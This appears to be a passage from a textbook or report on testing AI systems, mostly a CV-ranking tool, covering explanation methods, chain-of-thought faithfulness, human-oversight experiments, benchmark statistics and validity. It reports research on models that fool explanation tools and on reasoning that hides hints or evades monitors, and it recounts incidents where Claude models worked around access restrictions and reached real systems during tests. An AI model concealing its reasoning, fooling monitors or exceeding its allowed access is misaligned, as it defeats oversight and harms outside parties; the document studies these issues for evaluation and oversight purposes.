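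*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result of the randomisation test depends on the data and the task. It used composite images in which only one object determined the label, so the testers knew which object a good map should highlight. Guided Backpropagation passed the test on these images. A pass is weak evidence, because a method that returned random numbers would also give different maps for the trained and randomised networks. The test can do little more than disqualify an explanation method for a particular task.

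#### When methods disagree

Different explanation methods often give different reasons for the same output. In 2022 Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues compared six methods and measured, among other things, how many of the top features two methods share. The two explanations of the accountant's score, for example, share one of their top two features. Disagreement was common, and most of the 25 data scientists they interviewed had encountered it in their work. Many resolved it by using the method they preferred.

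Two explanation methods can disagree and both be correct if they answer different questions. For example, an applicant's thirty years of experience may contribute a great deal to their score, even though another year would add nothing. A requirement should therefore state whether an explanation must account for the score or identify what would change it. Otherwise, a provider can try several methods and give applicants whichever explanation looks least objectionable.

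A provider could also build a model to deceive explanation methods. Dylan Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that a classifier can discriminate by race while two widely used explanation methods, LIME and SHAP, attribute its decisions to harmless features. Both methods feed the classifier many artificial variations of an input, and it was built to detect these and switch to an unbiased rule. Testers can at least try an explanation method on a model with a planted fault, such as a penalty for certain postcodes, before they rely on it to find unknown faults.

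### The written reasoning of language models

Many language models write out a chain of thought, a text that works towards the answer, before they give it. This text may not show how the model actually reached its answer, even though it reads like an explanation. Testers check by adding a hint to the prompt that favours one answer. If the hint changes the model's answer, they look at whether the chain of thought mentions it.

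1. They ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer.
2. They ask again with a hint that points to another option, such as a remark that an expert favours C.
3. They keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option.
4. They count how often the reasoning in those cases acknowledges the hint.

If the hint changes 200 of 1,000 answers and the model acknowledges the hint in 80 of them, the faithfulness rate is 80 divided by 200, or 40 per cent. Some answers would have changed anyway, so testers should also repeat each question without a hint.

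Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that influenced its answers 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. *Lie to Me* (2026) got 74.8 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. It attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. A rate therefore means little unless the reader knows which hints were used and how acknowledgements were counted. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) examines this problem by applying three counting rules to the same data. Some rules are plainly too generous. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) counts a response as acknowledging the hint if it contains a phrase such as "note that", which appears in all sorts of reasoning. Comparisons within one study are safer, and *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models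 More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mention such hints significantly more often than other models do.

Which text people get to see also matters. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) searched for keywords in 10,506 cases where a hint had influenced the answer.

| | Final answer mentions the hint | Final answer does not |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mentions it | 32.4% | 55.4% |
| Reasoning does not | 0.5% | 11.8% |

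Someone who reads only the final answer, as an applicant normally would, would miss the hint in two thirds of these cases. Counting keywords probably also overstates how often the reasoning acknowledges the hint's influence, since a model that wrote "the hint says C, but I will work it out myself" and then chose C would count as having mentioned it.

Tests that use hints detect only justifications that a model makes up after the fact. Davies and Bearman describe two other faults. In the first, the model needs to produce the text to compute the answer, but the words do not reflect the computation. Testers look for this by deleting or altering steps and checking whether performance drops as expected. In the second, the exact wording carries a hidden code, so performance should drop when someone paraphrases the reasoning. No leading developer reports a full set of these tests.

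*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) scores whether a person can follow a model's written reasoning and whether it contains every step needed to reach the answer. Fluent but made-up reasoning could do well on both, so the scores don't establish that the model reached its answer that way.

A model's written reasoning can help someone catch misconduct even when it explains the model's behaviour poorly. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* says that reading this reasoning can be far more effective than watching actions and outputs alone. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released most of the test data and the code for OpenAI's metric in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*. The metric multiplies the share of bad cases a monitor catches by the share of harmless cases it clears, so a monitor that catches 80 per cent and clears 90 per cent scores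 0.72, and one that flags everything scores zero.

A fair objection to hint tests is that following a hint takes no thought, so a model has little need to write it down, whereas a hard problem may force it to write out its real reasoning. Scott Emmons and colleagues found in 2025 that models struggled to evade monitors when a task required written reasoning. But fewer tasks now require it. Davies and Bearman report that GPT-6 Astra can do many more tasks without written reasoning, and that OpenAI found the model's reasoning substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Jeffrey Wang and colleagues, examines the causes. Better text prediction in pretraining and some architecture changes improve models' ability to reason without written steps. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated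 data can make models better at controlling what they write. Wang and colleagues call their measures of both abilities imperfect proxies, but expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning. Testers therefore can't rely on one model's good faithfulness score to predict its successor's.

### Whether people understand

The direct way to test whether people understand a system is to have them predict what it will do. One group studies some CVs with their scores, another studies the same CVs with scores and explanations, and both then predict the scores of new CVs. The new CVs must come without explanations, because an explanation could give away the score. In a harder version, people predict how a score would change if, say, the applicant had no certificate. If the first group gets 60 per cent of its predictions right and the second gets 66 per cent, the tester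 needs roughly 1,000 predictions per group to detect the difference reliably.

In 2020, Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal tested whether five kinds of explanation helped people predict a model's behavior on text and tabular data. Few did. LIME improved predictions for tabular data, and explanations based on similar past cases helped people predict how changes to an input would affect the model's output. People's ratings of an explanation did not indicate whether it had helped them, so a satisfaction survey cannot replace this kind of test.

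Explanations can help people predict a system's output without helping them notice its mistakes. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) had about 3,800 people estimate apartment prices with the help of a model. Those who could see a simple model's two inputs and their weights predicted its output better. But people who could see a model's workings were worse at noticing when it was badly wrong about an unusual apartment, apparently because they had too much to look at. Julius Adebayo and colleagues (2020) showed people image classifiers' answers and saliency maps and asked them to judge whether the classifiers were defective. The participants relied mainly on the answers and failed to spot the defects from the maps.

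Explanations can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. Mark Steyvers and colleagues found in 2025 that users trusted a language model's answers more when the explanations were longer, although the longer explanations did not come with better answers. Wording that reflected the model's own uncertainty narrowed the gap. Michael Chromik and colleagues had found in 2021 that people rated their understanding of a system lower once they had to use it. Testers should therefore record confidence and accuracy separately, and an explanation that raises only confidence should fail. (Explanations can make people likelier to accept wrong advice as well, which is a matter for tests of human oversight.)

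A useful test would check whether the explanation helps the accountant find an error worth contesting. A tester could make the text extractor drop the second page of some volunteers' CVs, give half of those volunteers the explanation and the other half only their rank, and compare how many in each group work out that a page is missing. The volunteers should be people who apply for such jobs, since a data scientist might spot the problem from a list of weights that would mean nothing to most accountants.

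## Testing human oversight and the system in use

A system for ranking job applicants can pass every laboratory test and still treat applicants badly once an employer installs it. The testers may have assumed that a recruiter reads the top twenty CVs, but a busy one may read five. The employer may upload advertisements in a language the testers never tried, or require recruiters to justify in writing every decision that departs from the ranking, which will make such decisions rare. Testing the software alone cannot reveal these problems, so testers also have to study the people who supervise it and their working conditions.

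### From Article 14 to an experiment

Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk systems in use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. They must also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, these duties apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

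Most existing checks of oversight are controls, which an assessor can work through with a checklist. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) gives examples, such as whether there is a stop button and whether someone has warned the overseers about automation bias. But the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) counts oversight as effective only if it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes, and testing for that impact requires an experiment.

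1. Testers collect outputs and have independent experts establish which are wrong. They can also plant errors, for instance by dropping the second page of some CVs.
2. They mix right and wrong outputs in a proportion that the overseers do not know.
3. Overseers accept or reject each output on their usual screen, with their usual workload.
4. Testers count how many wrong outputs the overseers reject, and how many right ones.

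*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats this kind of monitoring as a signal detection task. The hit rate H is the share of wrong outputs that the overseer rejects, and the false alarm rate F is the share of right outputs that the overseer rejects. The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so that z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.9) = 1.28. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)].

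The sensitivity d′ measures how well the overseer tells wrong outputs from right ones, and is zero for someone who guesses. The criterion c measures how reluctant the overseer is to reject outputs, whether right or wrong, so a negative value means the overseer is eager to reject them.

Suppose three recruiters each check 200 decisions on whether an applicant meets the advertised conditions. The system got 40 of them wrong. Rejecting a decision reverses it, so a false alarm turns a correct decision into an incorrect one.

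| | Recruiter A | Recruiter B | Recruiter C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions rejected (of 40) | 28 | 36 | 4 |
| Right decisions rejected (of 160) | 16 | 64 | 2 |
| Hit rate | 70% | 90% | 10% |
| False alarm rate | 10% | 40% | 1.25% |
| d′ | 1.81 | 1.53 | 0.96 |
| c | 0.38 | −0.51 | 1.76 |
| Wrong decisions after review | 28 | 68 | 38 |

B catches the most errors, but more decisions end up wrong after B's review than when the system decides alone. C approves nearly everything, and training C to spot errors may help less than giving C more time or permission to disagree. If rejection only sent a CV to a second recruiter, B's false alarms would take up some working time, and B might be the best overseer of the three.

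The proportion of errors in the experiment greatly affects the results. If the system got only 10 of 1,000 decisions wrong and A kept the same rates, A would correct seven of them and wrongly change 99 correct ones. People also miss more when errors are rare. In a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching cluttered images for target objects missed 7 per cent of targets when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when one in a hundred did. A realistic experiment may therefore need a low error rate, and at 1 per cent an overseer has to review 4,000 outputs to see 40 errors.

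Langer and colleagues add that such studies need specialists and that their results may not carry over to another workplace. They suggest starting with a checklist and adding an experiment if the checklist gives no clear result. That seems too lenient for recruitment, because a checklist can give a clear result even when the oversight fails.

Unfair outputs are harder to use in these experiments than inaccurate ones because somebody has to decide what counts as an error. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) apply signal detection to both in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) discuss a hiring example with selection rates of 30 and 40 per cent for two groups. The ratio is 0.75, below the 0.8 threshold of the four-fifths rule, so an overseer who accepts it has missed an error under that rule, but perhaps not under another definition of fairness. A recruiter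 who sees one CV at a time would not notice the ratio anyway. *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (2023) proposes software that monitors a system's fairness during use and alerts the overseer to suspicious outputs. Testers could run the experiment with and without such alerts.

### Automation bias

In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The 10 suggestions in the training set were all correct, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists gave the correct rating.

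| Radiologist's experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists were right less than half the time when the system's suggestion was wrong. They also had more reason to be suspicious than most overseers, because the system was wrong in 30 per cent of cases and few hospitals would keep one with that error rate.

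People can adopt a system's bias as well as its mistakes. Kyra Wilson and colleagues (2025) had 528 people choose candidates for 16 occupations with help from simulated AI. Without AI, or with AI that had no racial preference, participants chose candidates from each racial group at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, participants favoured the same group in up to 90 per cent of cases. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes another experiment in which a score did not make people's decisions more accurate and, in some conditions, widened the racial disparity in those decisions.

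A model's effect on bias in people's hiring decisions varies with the model and the job. In *Investigations of Performance and Bias in Human-AI Teamwork in Hiring* (Peng, Nushi and colleagues, 2022), people chose candidates from written biographies and decided whether to use a model's recommendations. Accurate models improved their choices, but some models reduced bias in the joint decisions and others increased it. A fair ranking may not lead to fair choices. *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?* (2020) tested this with 1,079 participants who hired for shopping, event staffing and moving jobs, and found that the benefit of a fairer ranking depended heavily on the job. A provider that has tested only the model's bias therefore does not know how biased the final decisions will be.

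Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, surveyed 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. He argued in 2022 that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect of them, so the policies legitimise flawed systems. An agency can defend a bad algorithm by pointing to the official who makes the final decision, and blame that official when something goes wrong. Green wanted agencies to show, before using an algorithm, that it is appropriate and that the planned oversight works, and to submit this evidence to public review.

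Human oversight may work under some conditions and fail under others. Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, report mixed research results and say that, for oversight to succeed, overseers need the power to change what happens, access to the relevant information, self-control and suitable intentions. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) studied a real recruitment platform and found that recruiters who searched for candidates themselves produced lists that were fairer to women and men than those from automatic matching. More deliberation made the lists fairer still. This supports giving recruiters time, though searching for candidates is a different task from correcting a machine's list.

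Defenders of the AI Act can also argue that Article 14 adds to the rules on accuracy and data, so a provider may not use a human overseer to excuse a bad system. This answers Green's criticism only if someone tests whether the oversight is effective, and it is not enough for assessors to check that there is a stop button and a training course.

### The same application at three levels

NIST's ARIA programme (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI) tests an application with scripts, attackers and ordinary users. According to NIST's *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024), model testing checks that the application has its claimed capabilities, red teaming stress-tests it, and field testing examines how people normally use it. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot with seven applications from five organisations. The tasks were to plan meals,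 to plan trips, and to discuss a television series without giving away the plot, with spoilers standing in for private or dangerous information.

For the meal planner, the script contained requests for hamburgers and hot dogs, then for versions suitable for people with a nut allergy or coeliac disease. Red teamers tried to get forbidden ingredients into a recipe. Field testers planned a meal to their own taste, chatted until they had what they needed, and filled in a questionnaire.

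*Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) reports results for one application per task, with 51 red teamers and 19 field testers. The table uses figures from NIST (2025) on a scale from 0 to 10, where higher means riskier. The expert columns average the answers to the five questions that experts answered at every level. Users answered different questions, including ones about helpfulness and satisfaction.

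| Application | Script, experts | Red team, experts | Field, experts | Field, users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trip planner | 0.7 | 3.0 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| Television | 2.3 | 3.7 | 2.9 | 5.0 |
| Meal planner | 6.3 | 3.4 | 2.8 | 2.0 |

Scripted testing made two applications look safer than field testing did and made the meal planner look much worse, so a buyer could not correct laboratory scores by adding a safety margin. Greenberg and colleagues suggest that users of the meal planner may have missed faults that experts noticed, the model may handle scripted prompts poorly, or the prompts may not resemble real requests. The overall risk score is the highest of the scores from the three levels, so the meal planner's 6.3 came from scripted testing alone.

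The samples are small, and Greenberg and colleagues warn against using the scores to rank models because they have no margins of error. Experts also had trouble judging from the conversations whether an application had broken its rules on what to reveal or withhold. They answered "unable to determine" 111 times out of 741. NIST's *ARIA Program Overview* rules out using ARIA for certification. But ARIA's method of sending the same task through all three levels would suit other systems, and in September 2026 NIST published a planning manual for such evaluations.

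### Sandboxes and real-world testing under the AI Act

ARIA's field testers knew they were in a study and did not have to eat the meals, so the tests did not fully reproduce real use. The AI Act offers providers two ways to get closer to real use before they sell a system. One is a regulatory sandbox, where a provider develops and tests a system for a limited time under an authority's supervision. The authority issues an exit report, which the provider can use as evidence of compliance. A provider that follows the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith faces no fines under the Act, but remains liable for any damage.

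Article 60 lets providers of listed high-risk systems test them in real-world conditions outside a sandbox. Providers need an approved plan, and a test may last up to six months, extendable once by six more. Participants generally have to give informed consent and can withdraw at any time without giving a reason. The provider must also be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions.

A provider of the ranking system could run it on real vacancies while recruiters work as usual without seeing its output. The tester then compares the system's list with the recruiters' and asks experts to review the applicants on whom the lists differ. This protects applicants from the system's mistakes, but it can't reveal automation bias, because the recruiters never see the ranking. A later trial could show the ranking to half the recruiters, with a second person checking every rejection. Consent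 remains a difficulty, because applicants may fear that refusing will hurt their chances, and those who agree may differ from those who don't.

### Monitoring and retesting

Once a high-risk system is released, the Act requires its provider to collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its life, and to report serious incidents. Organisations that use the system must monitor it too. The table gives example measures for the ranking system.

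| Measure | Trigger | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| CVs with unreadable pages | More than 33 in 1,000 in a week | Text extraction and ranking tests |
| Invitation rates by group | Ratio below four fifths over three months | Fairness tests |
| Planted errors that recruiters catch | Fewer than 60% in a month | Oversight experiment |
| Complaints | One that reveals a new kind of fault | A new test for that fault |

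The first trigger is based on a normal extractor failure rate of 2 per cent, or 20 in 1,000 CVs. The standard deviation is √(1,000 × 0.02 × 0.98), about 4.4, so 33 failures is about three standard deviations above normal, and more than that will rarely occur by chance. A provider that tracks fifty measures every week will still get some false alarms each year, so it needs a quick way to check them before it repeats a whole set of tests.

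The rate at which recruiters override the ranking is easy to measure but hard to interpret. If it falls from 8 to 2 per cent, the system may have improved or the recruiters may have stopped looking. Planting errors can show which explanation is right. Airport security services similarly insert images of fictitious weapons into X-rays of luggage. In recruitment, testers should plant errors only in the files of invented applicants, so that nobody loses a job because a recruiter missed one.

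Earlier test results may no longer hold after an update. ISTQB would test an updated system as a new one, but the Act requires a new conformity assessment only after a substantial modification, which is roughly an unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. Providers can cheaply rerun automated tests after every change. Experiments with people cost far more, and Langer and colleagues leave open how often to repeat them after updates or changes of staff.

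An update that makes the model more accurate can still make oversight worse. Gagan Bansal and colleagues showed in 2019 that people learn when they can trust a system, and that an update can hurt the joint performance of person and system if it introduces mistakes where the system used to be reliable. For example, a recruiter may have learned to double-check how the system reads foreign degrees, while the new version misreads part-time work instead. A sensible rule would be to repeat the oversight experiment whenever automated tests show that the kinds of error have changed, even if there are fewer errors.

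### When tests do harm

Tests can affect people who never agreed to take part. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes how the company's model Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, and worked around restrictions on data and web access. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic calls the real-world impact minimal, but it suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations (Southern, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, 2026).

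Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four earlier incidents that the company considers much more serious. Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The instructions had described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the open internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but it didn't find the fourth, from January 2026, until August. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe.

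AISI deliberately enabled internet access in the July tests that led to its incident report. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. The testers had also switched off the safeguards that Anthropic builds into its general-release models, as is common when measuring what a model can do. Such tests need stronger containment than ordinary use, and testers have to check it before they start. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes another precaution, a classifier that detects unexpected internet access or attempts to escape a test, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

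Cutting off an agent's internet access makes a test safer but less realistic, especially if the agent is meant to book travel or fill in forms. Testers can build copies of websites or ask the owners of real ones for permission. Fictitious job applications can also harm people outside the test, though less seriously, because employers spend time on candidates who do not exist. Researchers usually can't ask for consent in advance, since an employer who knew about the test might behave differently. They can limit the harm by sending few applications to each employer and promptly declining any invitation, so the interview can go to a real applicant.

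## How far test results can be relied on

Suppose the provider of a CV-ranking system reports that it passed all 300 of its fairness tests. If all 300 CVs came from accountants in their thirties, the tests covered too narrow a range of applicants. If the tests mostly measured how well the system reads CVs, even 30,000 of them would reveal little about fairness.

### Coverage

Since coverage is always relative to a list, a tester needs several lists. The table gives invented figures for the ranking system.

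| List | What is on it | Exercised | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 12 requirements agreed with the customer | 9 | 75% |
| Groups | 12 combinations of sex and ethnic origin | 12 | 100% |
| Situations | 20 combinations of vacancy, language and file format | 5 | 25% |
| Pairs of input values | 138 pairs of personal characteristics | 138 | 100% |

The average of these figures is 75 per cent, even though nobody has tested three quarters of the situations. The five tested situations might still account for 90 per cent of all vacancies, so the tester should report that share too. Applicants for the remaining 10 per cent would have little protection whether or not the tester reports it.

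Combinations of input values are the hardest to cover. A tester who varies sex (2 values), age band (5), ethnic origin (6), religion (4) and disability (2) on otherwise identical CVs has 2 × 5 × 6 × 4 × 2 = 480 combinations to test. Pairwise testing requires only that each value of each attribute appear at least once with each value of every other attribute. This takes at least 30 CVs, because age band and ethnic origin alone form 30 pairs and each CV can contain only one of them.

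In this case 30 CVs are also enough. The tester draws a grid with a row for each age band and a column for each ethnic origin. Each cell is one CV. The tester then writes a religion in every cell so that each row and each column contains all four. Sex and disability are added in the same way, while checking that the remaining pairs are covered. Software usually does this. As the number of attributes grows, a smaller share of the possible combinations needs to be tested. *FairSense* (2025), which simulates how the fairness of a system develops over time, gives an example with ten yes/no settings, in which 12 of the 1,024 possible configurations cover every pair.

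Pairwise testing works well for ordinary software because many faults depend on only one or two settings, but discrimination may depend on three or more. The 30 CVs contain only half of the 60 combinations of sex, age band and ethnic origin, so the tester could miss a system that marks down only older women from one ethnic group. Covering every combination of any three attributes would take at least 120 CVs. One trial per combination is also enough only for faults that appear every time, such as a crash, and cannot reveal that a group's invitation rate is five percentage points too low.

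Researchers have adapted combinatorial coverage to machine learning. *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics* (2023) defines it as the share of valid combinations that appear in a dataset, which excludes impossible cases such as a 20-year-old with thirty years' experience. In *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022) used this measure on images of handwritten digits to choose test sets that stress a model. They also defended it against critics of coverage measures in machine learning. For ethical requirements, it is most useful for finding gaps in testing, since full coverage does not mean that the system passed or that the tester judged its outputs correctly.

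### How many cases are enough

A system that passes 300 independent tests without a failure could still have a true failure rate close to 1 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence, as ISTQB's example of 299 cases implies. For other numbers of tests, if none fail, dividing 3 by the number of tests gives the approximate upper limit on the failure rate. If the 300 tests are spread evenly over six ethnic groups, each group has only 50, and the failure rate in any one of them could be nearly 6 per cent.

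Comparing two groups takes more cases. Suppose the system is right about 70 per cent of the time when it judges whether applicants meet the advertised conditions. With n cases in each group, the margin of error for the difference is

1.96 × √(2 × 0.7 × 0.3 / n).

For a margin of five percentage points, n has to be about 650.

| What the tester wants to show (at 95% confidence) | Cases needed |
|---|---|
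| Failure rate below 1%, no failures observed | 299 |
| Failure rate below 1%, one failure observed | 473 |
| Failure rate below 0.1%, no failures observed | about 3,000 |
| Difference between two groups, to within 5 points | about 650 per group |
| The same, to within 2.5 points | about 2,600 per group |
| An 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 5 points | about 1,300 per group |
| Effect of swapping names, to within 5 points, if a swap changes 10% of decisions | about 150 pairs |

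Name swaps need fewer cases because the two CVs in a pair are otherwise identical, so differences between applicants cancel out. But 650 cases for each of the 480 combinations above would come to 312,000 CVs. A tester therefore has to decide which groups need a precise measurement and which need only a check for large faults.

These figures assume independent cases. If a tester makes 300 CVs by writing ten versions of each of 30 templates, a system that misreads one version will probably misread the other nine. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of versions per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. If ρ is 0.5, the 300 CVs give about as much information as 55 independent ones. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) set out methods of this kind for language models when developers usually reported test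 scores without a margin of error.

#### Many comparisons

A tester who makes many comparisons is likely to find some differences by chance. If each of 20 independent comparisons has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. Testers usually correct for this by making each comparison stricter, for example by allowing it only a 0.25 per cent chance of a false alarm (5 per cent divided by 20). To keep the margin of error at five percentage points, the tester then needs about 1,500 cases per group instead of 650. Without the extra cases, the tester will miss more real discrimination than under the original threshold.

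For a fairness test, it may be better to flag every difference under the ordinary rule and then retest the flagged differences on new cases. An accidental difference has only a 0.25 per cent chance of being flagged both times, and the tester needs extra cases only for differences flagged in the first round. Chance will also make a system look fairer than it is if the provider tries 20 fairness measures, or 20 versions of the system, and publishes only the best result. The provider should therefore fix the comparisons in advance and report all of them.

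Published rankings of models often do not account for these problems. *evalci* (2026), which presents free software for such calculations, reanalysed a public comparison of several models. After correction for multiple comparisons, a third of the differences between models ranked next to each other were not statistically significant.

### Repeated runs

Since outputs can vary from run to run, testers also need to know how often a system answers a question correctly on every run. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) measured this in *Humanity's First Exam* with 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three close variants. The researchers ran each question six times on 18 models.

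If a model answers a question correctly in c of six runs, the chance that four runs drawn at random are all correct is C(c,4)/C(6,4), where C(a,b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With five correct runs out of six, a model scores 83 per cent on a single try but only 5/15, or 33 per cent, on this stricter measure. Multiplying the results for the four questions in a family gives the chance that all 16 answers are right.

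| Model | Right on a single try | All 16 answers right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

The five best models scored 96 to 98 per cent on a single try and averaged 86 per cent on the strict measure, which counts a question as correct only if all 16 tries are right. If failures were spread at random across questions, a model scoring 97.8 per cent on a single try would get all 16 right on only 70 per cent of questions (0.978¹⁶). GPT-6.2 Astra does much better because it gets a few questions wrong nearly every time and almost all the others right. In hiring, consistent errors like these are easier to find and fix, but they are worse for the applicants affected, who would fail again however often they applied.

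Among the 12 best models, 61 to 85 per cent of the families with any wrong answer had only one wrong answer out of four. A tester who tried a single wording would have missed most of those faults. The percentages do not apply to everyday questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong during development. Individual human raters also made mistakes, answering 91 per cent of the original questions correctly. The strict measure still suits any requirement that must hold every time, such as never giving one applicant another's address.

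Other choices in the set-up also affect test results. *Measured or Real?* (2026) ran 15 models on 2,365 school science questions in 32 configurations, which differed in wording, order of the answer options and number of worked examples. It measured how reliably the results showed which questions were hard for a model, on a scale from 0 to 1. A single configuration never scored above 0.65, but averaging over all 32 gave at least 0.85 for every model that did better than guessing.

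Repeating a test on the same cases is no substitute for testing new ones. Suppose a system is right 70 per cent of the time, and about 70 per cent of the variation in its results lies between CVs rather than between runs on the same CV. A test of 100 CVs, run once each, has a margin of error of 9 points. Running each CV ten times reduces the margin only to 7.7 points, whereas using the same 1,000 runs on 1,000 different CVs would reduce it to 2.8.

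*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST, 2026) distinguishes a system's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on all questions of that kind. Two systems can differ significantly on the fixed set but not on all questions of that kind. Regulators and applicants mostly care about accuracy on all such questions, so the margin of error has to allow for the choice of questions. NIST also proposes a statistical model that separates variation between questions from variation between runs. This model can give narrower margins of error, but it depends on more assumptions about the data.

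### Whether a test measures what it is named after

A large, carefully repeated test can still measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property it is named after. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the construct validity of 445 language model benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule) from leading computing conferences. It is separate from Rismani and colleagues' collection of measures, which has almost the same title.

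Of the 445 papers, 78 per cent defined what they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were of contested concepts, such as "harmlessness". Fewer than 10 per cent used complete real-world tasks. About 12 per cent took their test items only from data that were easily available, which can distort a test. For example, questions from an exam that bans calculators use numbers that are easy to work with, so a good score does not predict how a model handles harder numbers. Only 16 per cent used margins of error or statistical tests to compare models, and only 53 per cent gave any evidence that the benchmark was valid.

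Most papers in the review had one main reviewer, and when two people assessed the same paper, their agreement was only moderate. The figures on statistics, however, leave little room for interpretation. The review also stops at 2024 and leaves out tests that companies keep private. Bean and colleagues recommend, among other things, that authors define the property they are testing, measure its parts separately, check whether errors come from some unrelated difficulty, and explain why the tasks represent the property.

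#### Safety scores that follow general ability

One way to check a test's validity is to compare how it and other tests rank models. Two tests of the same property should rank models in a similar order, and tests of different properties should agree less. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and analysed 48 of them. Benchmarks for the same kind of ability mostly agreed. But benchmarks for refusing harmful requests, detecting unsafe content or avoiding bias often agreed weakly or not at all with others given the same label. Rankings on some tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more strongly related to rankings on ability tests than to one another.

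Accuracy on BBQ, a widely used test of social bias, may partly reflect how well a model reasons. One of its questions states that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. Models' rankings by accuracy on BBQ were closer to their rankings on reasoning tests than to their rankings on other bias tests. Desai and colleagues note that this accuracy score is often the only measure of bias that companies report for a new model.

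Among tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared scoring format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared subject did. Two tests that use a language model to grade free text may therefore produce similar rankings because of how they are graded.

In *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues (2024) found that many safety scores rise with general ability, and warned that a developer could present ordinary progress as progress in safety. Such scores can still be valid, since a more capable model may really be less likely to fall back on a stereotype when a question is ambiguous. Safety tests can also disagree without being invalid, because "bias" covers several different faults. Testers can look for better evidence by comparing models of similar ability, or by training a bias into a model and checking whether its score falls. Some tests do well when compared with other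 tests. Rankings on OR-Bench, which measures needless refusals, were much closer to those on other tests of needless refusal than to those on tests of ability.

### Automated graders

Many tests produce more text than people can read, so testers have a language model grade it. How often this grader agrees with people depends on what it has to judge. In *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), the grader compared answers with a reference answer and disagreed with human annotators on 4 to 5 of 100 examples. *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) reports a joint exercise by the Singapore AI Safety Institute and its Korean counterpart. There, the grader disagreed with people in 6 to 7 per cent of cases on whether an agent had done its task correctly, but in 18 per cent on whether it had handled data safely.

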